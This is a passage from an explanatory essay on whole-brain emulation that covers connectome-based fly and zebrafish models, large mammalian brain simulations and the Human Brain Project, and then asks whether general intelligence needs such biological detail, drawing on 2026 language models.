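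Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Trained models built with only the connections between cell types, without the detailed pattern between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Nearly all the neurons in this model have a single compartment and don't spike. Lappalainen and colleagues defend the single compartment by pointing out that many neurons in the fly's visual system are small, so voltage is similar throughout the cell. They made an exception for CT1, a giant neuron that stretches across the whole optic lobe, and gave it a separate compartment for each of the branches that work almost independently. This supports the critics' point that some neurons need a spatial structure, but it also shows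 that modellers can limit that structure to the neurons that need it.

### How far the fly results go

These models are evidence against the strongest form of the criticism, which holds that a network of simple neurons can't reproduce what a brain does because too much of the computing happens inside each cell. Shiu's group left out dendrites, glia, neuropeptides and nearly all differences between neurons, but their model still predicted which cells make a fly eat or groom, without being tuned to each behaviour. For these circuits, the pattern of connections contains most of the information needed to make such predictions.

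The fly simulations are much weaker evidence about brains in general, partly because of how flies develop. Mineault points out that the wiring of fly brains is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. Counting synapses may be a good way to estimate the strength of a connection when evolution has set that strength through the number of synapses. It may work less well when experience has made some synapses much stronger than others that look similar under the microscope.

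The tests were also coarse. In most of them, an experimenter switched on a chosen group of neurons in an otherwise silent model and checked whether a particular cell fired. A living brain is never silent, and its responses change with hunger, arousal and recent experience. The connections in both models stay fixed while they run, so neither model can learn from what happens to the simulated fly. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain".

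Predictions become less reliable at the level of individual cells. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford University compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from the fly's visual system. Cell types with some similar connections didn't necessarily respond to similar things, and large neurons didn't always respond to proportionally large areas of the visual field, although many models assume they do. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such models may give a good sketch of what a brain area does but shouldn't be trusted for every cell.

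The difference between the tests helps explain why wiring seems to predict neural responses so much better in the fly than in the worm. Randi's group asked how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu's group mostly asked whether a signal would get through a few well-studied circuits. The worm model also did reasonably well on the easier question of which responses would be larger. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever neuromodulators or other signals outside synapses play a large part, and they cite the worm results as a reason.

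Lappalainen's 50 trained models reached similar scores with different settings, so copying a particular fly also raises the problem seen in the crab's stomach circuit. Some of those settings may make up for biology that the model omits. For example, a longer time constant could take the place of a slow receptor.

### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It calls the work an integration of existing models, and explains where each part came from:

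| Part of the demonstration | How it works |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's LIF model, with the same simplifications |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, which has little effect on what the fly does |
| Link from brain to body | a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, with effects chosen by hand |
| Walking | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | an existing physical model with 87 joints |

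Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and sends commands back to the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae, and if this makes the neurons that trigger grooming fire, the body performs the movement. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon uses only a handful. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

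The brain model therefore helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but it doesn't compute the leg movements. Shiu's group had already shown that the model could activate the neurons for feeding and grooming without a body, so the video adds little evidence about how much detail a brain simulation needs. Eon says that its results don't prove that the wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, says that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly". It also doesn't have all the minimum properties of an emulation listed in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-wrote.

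Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little about the simulation controlling it. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on the visual model, said that a random network connected to the body the way Eon connected its model might also make the fly walk.

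Brunton's result applies even more directly to simulations that train the connectome itself. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller and trained it with reinforcement learning until it could move a simulated body in several ways. Such a controller can learn to walk without processing signals as a fly's brain does. To find out what the wiring contributes, researchers must train a shuffled connectome in the same way and compare the two. Shiu's group made a similar comparison for the response to sugar, so that result is stronger evidence than the videos.

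### Fly brains playing video games

Modellers who have a map of only the brain have little choice but to invent its link to the body. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard University, told The Transmitter that the earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat". In September 2026, researchers at Janelia, Cambridge and Google released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026), it covers the brain, both optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, according to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. With the nerve cord included, a simulation can in principle follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

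Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a project in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. A video of another project, which uses the map to play *Super Mario 64*, shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls.

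Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some projects add a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome, and others train the connectome's own connections. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases, because the training can produce the behaviour without it. He considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

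The games therefore provide very little evidence about whether LIF neurons are good enough. A simulated fly might play badly because it lacks some important biology or because it received signals that make no sense to a fly, and it might play well because of the training.

### Forecasting the activity of a fish's brain

Researchers have the fly's full wiring diagram but can record only about 1% of its neurons at once, by Schons's estimate. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record about 80% of their neurons, but their complete wiring diagram is still in progress. Some models of the fish already reproduce particular behaviours. Schons describes simZFish, a 2024 model that combines a simple network of neurons with a simulated body and eyes to study how the fish responds to what it sees. There is also a swimming robot version.

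Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) built *ZAPBench*, a public test, from recordings of one larval zebrafish. They held the fish's head still for two hours, showed it nine kinds of visual display and recorded calcium in 71,721 neurons about once a second. A model receives either the last 4 frames (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and must predict every neuron's activity for the next half minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

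The researchers compared several machine-learning models with two simple forecasts. One repeats each neuron's recent average activity, and the other repeats its average response to the same display earlier in the experiment. Most models did better than both forecasts overall, but not always by much. When the models were given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second forecast at the end of the half minute.

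Given four minutes of activity, four quite different models scored about the same, even though one of them predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past. Neurons drive one another, so activity in the rest of the brain should help predict what each one does. Lueckmann and colleagues think the models may be failing to use this information. The recording may also have lost some of it, since a signal can pass through many neurons in the second between two frames.

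The researchers also kept one of the nine displays out of the training data to test the models on something new. One model, TiDE, did poorly because it had relied on information about which display the fish was seeing. One would expect this weakness in a simulation that matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the processes behind them.

The remaining errors are not a reliable measure of missing biology, because none of these models is designed to represent neurons or synapses. Some of the activity is also random, and nobody knows how much error the best possible forecast would have. Lueckmann and colleagues list factors the recording doesn't capture, including neuromodulators, changes in how excitable neurons are, and smells or sounds the fish may have noticed.

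The test should become more informative once the fish's wiring has been mapped. After the recording, the team imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope in enough detail to see its synapses, and in 2025 specialists were still correcting the computer's reconstruction. When the map is finished, modellers will be able to build a network of simple neurons from that fish's connectome and compare the network's forecasts with the recorded activity. They could then add omitted processes one at a time, such as the slow build-up of glial calcium that makes a fish give up, and check whether the forecasts improve on parts of the recording that were not used to fit the model.

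## What have large simulations of mammalian brains achieved?

No one has mapped a mammal's complete connectome yet, so modellers have to guess most of the wiring when they simulate a mammalian brain. They have been building these simulations for more than twenty years, and limited computing power has mostly forced them to choose between size and detail. The largest simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but every neuron is modelled as a single point. The most detailed ones include dendrites and ion channels, and the biggest of these simulates a mouse's cortex.

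### As many neurons as a human brain

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich ran the first simulation the size of a human brain. It had 100 billion of his two-variable neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, and ran on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The cluster couldn't store that many synapses, so the program regenerated them at every step. The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from real brains, but it had no task to perform.

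In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses whose strengths could change with learning, and it ran hundreds of times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in journalists, and called the claim a hoax. He objected that the neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels and that the whole model was less complex than an ant's brain, but IBM stood by the work.

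Markram's project itself ran on an IBM supercomputer, a Blue Gene/P that *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010) describes as its centrepiece. The dispute was about what counts as simulating a brain. In his paper, Modha claimed only that the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, which it did in number of neurons and synapses. Markram was right that this didn't make it a model of a cat's brain. But he pointed only to the detail missing from the simulated neurons, and nobody had shown that adding branches and ion channels would make such a network behave more like a cat.

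Later teams used brain scans to make their models' wiring less arbitrary. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a model with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, and each simulated second took roughly one to two minutes. The group adjusted the model until its activity matched a person's functional MRI signals, which track blood oxygen instead of spikes.

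*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) also describes testing the model on a task in which a person rated 18 pleasant pictures. The researchers worked out from the person's scans what input the visual areas had probably received, and injected that as current instead of showing the model the pictures. Averaged across the cortex, the simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75. This is a close match, but the researchers had fitted the model to those signals, so it is weak evidence that the model could predict new ones. They then predicted the person's ratings from the simulated activity, using a separate regression trained on the real brain's activity.

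Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, call the work an important computational milestone, though they say such experiments represent the brain only in broad outline. They add that researchers would ideally run simulations much faster than real time, because learning and many diseases unfold over weeks or months. At one minute per simulated second, simulating a month takes five years.

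In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of synapses. Their model has 86 billion LIF neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and it ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. MRI scans set how many neurons each small block of brain contains and how likely two blocks are to be connected. An average block of cortex has about 870,000 neurons, and the scans don't show which of them connect, so the program draws the individual connections, their strengths and delays at random.

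Feng and colleagues show spikes from 5,638 of the model's 86 billion neurons in two versions, one representing a healthy brain and the other epilepsy. Neurons in the epileptic version fire in more irregular clusters. The researchers don't compare either pattern with spikes recorded from people, and they don't give the model a task to perform.

The run used about 1% of the machine's peak processing speed. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. This fits the conclusion that memory and communication now limit such simulations more than arithmetic does.

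Like Izhikevich, Feng and colleagues can save memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. A random number generator can recreate random synapses from a short seed, but not the changes made by experience, so the method works only for a brain that never learns. LineShine probably has enough memory to store 100 trillion changing synapses, but Feng and colleagues say they left learning out because biologists don't know enough to set its parameters across the whole brain.

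### The human cortex on JUPITER

Markus Diesmann of the Jülich research centre in Germany told Deutschlandfunk (2013) that the next generation of supercomputers would have enough memory to represent every synapse in the human brain. One of these, JUPITER, is at Jülich. In January 2026, Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that his team had shown it could run a network of 20 billion neurons on JUPITER, about as many as the human cortex has.

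*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, the team had four processors each build their share of such a network without simulating any activity. The figures for JUPITER, 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, are extrapolations. The team does not seem to have published a full run since.

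The test network was also random, with two types of neuron and 11,250 inputs to each neuron, and was designed to test the software. The Jülich group's scientific models are much smaller. One represents a square millimetre of tissue from each of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. It takes about 15 seconds to simulate one second, and its activity resembles that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a similar model of one human hemisphere, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. This model reproduces some features of human spike recordings and MRI signals, but only when the connections between areas are strong enough.

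A full run on JUPITER would still be an advance over the other human-scale models, because Golosio and colleagues plan to store every synapse individually. Modellers could then give each synapse its own strength and change it as the network learns.

### Detailed pieces of cortex

In 2015, Markram and more than 80 colleagues published an alternative to IBM's approach in the journal *Cell*. They reconstructed about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and every neuron is a compartmental model with realistic branches. The group sorted the cells into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour.

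The group had no wiring diagram of the tissue, so they placed the digital cells in the volume, found every point where an axon came close to a dendrite, and removed most of these contacts until the number of synapses matched the available measurements. Experimenters had characterised only a couple of dozen of the roughly 1,900 possible types of connection, so the group used general rules to estimate the properties of the rest.

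The simulation then reproduced the results of several experiments without further tuning. The group had fitted the single neurons and synapses to recordings, but hadn't adjusted the network to produce the right activity. Some model neurons fired in step with their neighbours while others fired independently, as in living animals, and the response to simulated touch signals resembled recordings from rats whose whiskers had been moved.

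The model's activity also changed sharply with the concentration of calcium outside the cells. At the level typical of brain-slice experiments, the whole network fired in synchronised bursts. At a lower level, closer to that in a living brain, neurons fired more independently. The group represented calcium's effect mainly by changing how likely synapses were to release transmitter, so a simple adjustment was enough to include a chemical that had a large effect on the network.

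The reconstruction left out glia, neuromodulators, electrical synapses and learning. It also had no body or behaviour, so it couldn't show whether its detail helps an animal do anything. The group never showed that every feature the reconstruction reproduced required that detail. Doing so would have meant replacing the neurons with simpler ones and repeating the tests. The Blue Brain Project's *Blue Brain’s Scientific Milestones* lists a 2024 successor with 4.2 million detailed neurons, which covers a much larger part of the same cortex.

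In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues extended compartmental models to the whole mouse cortex. They simulated about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, which took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity. According to Liz Dueweke of the Allen Institute in Seattle, the institute's databases of cell types and connections supplied the biological data. The model lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Tadashi Yamazaki, who co-led the work, said in GEN's *Brain simulation* that it was a technical feat but "only the first step".

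The run provides a check on the theoretical estimates of computing power. Feng and colleagues report that it sustained about $7.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At 32 seconds per simulated second, that is

$$\frac{7.3 \times 10^{15} \times 32}{9 \times 10^6} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s per neuron in real time.}$$

Simulating 86 billion such neurons would take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, close to the corrected estimate for Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level.

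### A small model that does something

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun, a model designed to reproduce behaviour. Published in *Science* in 2012, it has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, an eye that receives images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a simulated arm that writes its answers. It performs eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, repeating a list, counting, gambling for rewards and completing simple patterns like those in intelligence tests. The same network does all eight, and a symbol in the input determines which one it performs.

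Spaun's designers worked out its wiring themselves rather than taking it from a connectome. They decided what each group of neurons should represent and what it should compute and pass on, guided by what neuroscientists know about the corresponding brain area. They then solved for the connection strengths that would make the neurons do this. Spaun has some human weaknesses, such as remembering the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. But it can't learn a ninth task by itself. Most of its connections are fixed, and its abilities come from its designers' theory of how the brain works. Advocates of brain emulation hope to do without such a theory.

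In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014), Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued that no single level of detail is right for every purpose. They wrote that a model should be tied to behaviour and that its builders should be able to add or remove detail depending on the question. They were sceptical of insisting on one level of detail and expecting interesting behaviour to emerge.

Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo followed this advice in 2016 with BioSpaun, which replaced some of Spaun's LIF neurons with compartmental models. It did about as well as the original at recognising digits, remembering lists and counting. The extra detail also let them test how a drug that blocks sodium channels would change the model's behaviour, which they couldn't have done with LIF neurons. This is one of the few direct comparisons of simple and detailed neurons in a model that performs tasks.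 It suggests that simple neurons are enough for these tasks, but Eliasmith's group had designed the network around functions that LIF neurons could already carry out, which left little room for dendrites to improve it.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons; synapses | Time per simulated second | Source of wiring | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | point | 100 billion; almost 1 quadrillion | 50 days | random, with realistic layout | brain-like rhythms |
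| IBM, 2009 | point | 1.6 billion; 8.9 trillion | several minutes or more | published anatomy | brain-like rhythms |
| Fudan | point | 86 billion; 47.8 trillion | 1 to 2 minutes | MRI scans | matched MRI signals after fitting |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | point | 86 billion; 100 trillion | not reported | MRI scans, then random | healthy and epileptic firing patterns |
| Jülich macaque model | point | 4.1 million; 24 billion | 15 seconds | anatomical data | activity like that of a resting monkey |
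| Blue Brain, 2015 | compartmental | 31,000; 37 million | slower than real time | inferred from cell shapes | reproduced several recordings |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | compartmental | 9 million; 26 billion | 32 seconds | databases of cells and connections | ran at this scale |
| Spaun, 2012 | point | 2.5 million | about 2 hours | calculated from the desired functions | eight tasks |

The only model in the table that performs a range of tasks has fewer neurons than all the others except the rat reconstruction. So far, neither size nor biological detail has produced intelligent behaviour by itself. This doesn't show that they never could, because the wiring in all the larger models is mostly guessed, which could ruin a simulation at any level of detail.

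### The Human Brain Project

Markram wanted to extend the Blue Brain approach to humans, and in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* he described the aim as a complete simulation of the human brain. Many neuroscientists were hostile from the start. At a 2012 meeting in Bern, one called the proposal "crap", according to an account reproduced by Weizmann USA. The European Commission nevertheless chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two research programmes each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

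In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, which eventually gathered about 800 signatures. The immediate cause was a plan to remove research on cognition, such as memory and decision-making, from the project's core. The signatories wrote that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and might fail to meet its goals. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project.

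The project's leaders replied that its main purpose was to build computing tools for brain research, and that studies of cognition could continue in separately funded partner projects. A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich centre, largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. It recommended bringing cognitive research back into the core, changing the management and setting more realistic goals. The three-person executive committee that had run the project, which included Markram, was dissolved.

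The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed maps of the human brain, thousands of papers and EBRAINS, a shared platform of data and simulation software that the Jülich group still uses, but no simulation of the human brain. Because the project changed course early, its outcome is weak evidence about whether Markram chose the right level of detail. The critics had objected mainly to its management and priorities, and many also thought that neuroscientists didn't yet know enough to fill such a model with data.

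### Measuring enough to fill the model

That last objection has become more important as computers have improved. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2026 review, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, that measurement now limits a copy of a living person's brain more fundamentally than the number of neurons researchers can simulate. The review, summarised in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, proposes ranking such models by how finely, completely and repeatedly researchers can measure the brain being modelled. By that standard, a model with 86 billion neurons and wiring from MRI scans ranks low.

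Electron microscopes can show individual synapses but generally need dead, chemically fixed tissue. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2024 reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain. MRI covers the whole brain of a living person but can't resolve single neurons. Zhang's group therefore expects future models to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics about cell types and MRI scans of the person.

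Cost is another obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent fish connectomes at about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, even if human neurons were no harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

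Adding biological detail makes the measurement problem worse, because somebody must measure or guess the strength and speed of every new mechanism. A leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron needs about four numbers. A compartmental neuron with 12 types of ion channel, each with a separate density in the cell body, the axon and two kinds of dendrite, would need 48, not counting how fast the channels open and close. For the 207 cell types in the rat reconstruction, the total would rise from about 800 to about 10,000. Adding astrocytes or neuropeptides would require more numbers, such as release rates and receptor densities.

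As with the crab's stomach circuit, recording ordinary activity may not be enough to determine these numbers, and Zanichelli and colleagues say this is often true of brain models. Sometimes even changing the input doesn't help. Take a cell with two channels, A and B, that are always open and push the voltage towards the same resting value. A steady current $I$ raises the voltage by

$$\Delta u = \frac{I}{g_A + g_B},$$

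where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the conductances of the two channels. If they are 3 and 7 nanosiemens, a current of 100 picoamperes raises the voltage by 10 mV. If they are 7 and 3, it does exactly the same, and so does every other current. A drug that blocks channel A separates the two cases, because the rise becomes 14 mV in the first cell and 33 mV in the second.

A simpler model with one combined conductance would have predicted the ordinary activity just as well, using one number instead of two, but it couldn't have predicted the drug's effect. Extra detail is therefore most useful when researchers have data to constrain it or a question that depends on it. Without such data, a detailed model may have more ways to be wrong than a simple one.

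Detail can also make measurement easier, because researchers can sometimes measure a channel's density directly, while a single combined number may depend on many things at once. Markram hoped to use this by finding which genes are active in each type of neuron and deducing the cell's electrical behaviour from them, a plan described in National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain*. This could greatly reduce the number of separate recordings, but gene activity is an indirect guide to how many working channels a cell has and where they are.

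Machine learning can compensate for some of the missing measurements. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to train an AI model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, far more than in an ordinary imaging study. Such a model might predict brain signals very well, which would make it a simulation but not necessarily an emulation.

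The shortage of data affects emulation at every scale, but it is worst for mammals. Even in mice, the largest recordings cover about a million cortical neurons, under 2% of the brain's total. Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps to stay ahead of activity recordings for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what many cells do from their structure and molecules. They also recommend switching chosen neurons on or off, as in the worm and fly experiments, but researchers can do this only to a very limited extent in people.

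## Does general intelligence require any of this detail?

Gaps in measurement are a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but they delay general intelligence only if copying a brain is the way to get it. Critics who argue that a faithful emulation is far off have to show that dendrites, glia and molecules take part in the brain's computing, and that nobody will soon measure and simulate them well enough. To argue that general intelligence is far off too, they must also show that no machine can be generally intelligent unless it reproduces these processes or does something equally demanding in their place.

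Experiments on brains can't establish that premise, because they only show how one kind of intelligent system works. The premise is about machines, so the best test is what machines can do without the biology.

### What networks of simple units can do

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to hold conversations and carry out tasks. They consist mostly of simple artificial units, with no spikes, branches, glia or neuromodulators. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. This difference makes language models a good test of whether general intelligence requires biological detail.

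One measure of their abilities is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human graders judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for its successor.

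Anthropic also reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, translating it into a form a computer can check line by line.

These abilities don't require glia, dendritic spikes or molecular memory, because the systems have none of them. The brain may still rely on all three to produce the same abilities.

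A critic could reply that language models contain a substitute for some of this biology. Their attention mechanism multiplies signals together, so one part of the input can change the effect of another, much as inputs on the same dendrite can. Intelligence may need interactions of this kind, but ordinary matrix multiplication can supply them, so they are no reason to expect that a machine must simulate dendrites.

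Another reply is that language models learned from text written by people, whose brains had all this biological detail. That explains where much of the models' knowledge came from, but it doesn't mean the models need the same biology to use it. They also couldn't have copied the answers to the black-hole problems from that text, because nobody had written them down.

The better objection is that these systems still fall short of people in some ways, and the missing biology might be part of the reason. Even Fable 5.2 failed to match the professional on 59% of the freelance projects.

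### Energy, learning from few examples and continual learning

Critics can point out that brains are unusually good at running on little energy, learning from few examples, and continuing to learn throughout life without losing most of what they already know.

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 would use about 150,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days of training. That is about what 43,000 brains use in their first 20 years.

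The comparison changes once a model is trained, because one server can run it for many people at once. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and serves 100 users at a time, or 100 watts per user. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces about 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-word page takes 13 seconds and uses about 0.35 watt-hours. A person who spends an hour writing the page uses 20 watt-hours in the brain alone. Even if the model also writes ten times as much hidden reasoning, it uses about 4 watt-hours.

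The brain's low energy use is a poor reason to simulate its biology, because a computer will use more energy calculating what an ion channel does than the channel itself uses. Matching the brain's efficiency requires different hardware rather than a more detailed simulation.

Children also learn from far fewer examples than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language. But children learn by seeing and touching things too, and evolution has given their brains a useful structure to start with. Their advantage might come from those sources, from a better learning rule or from molecular machinery, and the comparison alone can't show which.

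Once trained, language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in 2026 Claude Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. This is progress on the weakness critics identified, though first place among AI systems doesn't mean the model learns as efficiently as a person.

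Continual learning is the critics' best remaining case. Companies usually fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it. If they simply train it further on new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can mix old material into the new training, but the amount to repeat keeps growing. They can also protect the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, but many such methods require the boundaries between tasks to be specified.

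Current models partly get around this by keeping information outside their connections. Claude Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, and agents can save notes for later. These methods work well for remembering facts about a project but less well for building a skill over years.

Biology may offer a better solution, but an engineer could borrow it without simulating a cell. Candidates include Benna and Fusi's fast and slow synaptic variables and the way some astrocytes may help determine which memories last. Storing four numbers per connection instead of one would quadruple the memory needed for connection strengths, a far smaller increase than molecular simulation requires.

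### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that AI would run into the same obstacles as brain science. Their *MIT Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They argued that getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, all of which they thought unlikely by 2045.

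Their main reason was a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find left to explain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study keeps revealing more variation in the brain's structure. They also argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also needs to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats this example.

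The example is a good argument about emulation, but people can fly without simulating a bird. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of muscles and feathers.

The complexity brake describes brain science fairly well. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago, a doubling every 3.8 years. At that rate, going from a million neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take about another 60 years.

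Allen and Greaves were much less accurate about building AI from scratch, which they expected the same brake to slow. AI Impacts pointed out that their article gave too little evidence for its claims about the pace of either field.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complains that Allen does not seem to have read his 2005 book and has not addressed its arguments. One of them is that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because the design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, an answer to another critic, that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He concludes that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain.

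That ratio is roughly plausible. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which is 80 to 270 million times the size of Kurzweil's compressed genome. More detailed models need more memory.

The biologist PZ Myers rejected this reasoning in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the genome is not a blueprint, because a brain develops through countless interactions between genes, proteins, cells and their surroundings, and nobody can read the result directly from the DNA. This is a strong objection to building a brain from its genome, since a short set of instructions can take enormous computation to carry out. The size of the genome limits how much evolution had to specify, but not how much computing the finished brain needs.

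AI engineers later found a compact design of their own. The code to define and train a small language model fits in a few hundred lines, and nearly all the information in the model comes from its training data. This supports Kurzweil's broader view that a simple design can acquire complex abilities by learning. But he expected the design to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and most recent progress has come from experiments with artificial networks instead.

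### Brain estimates in AI forecasts

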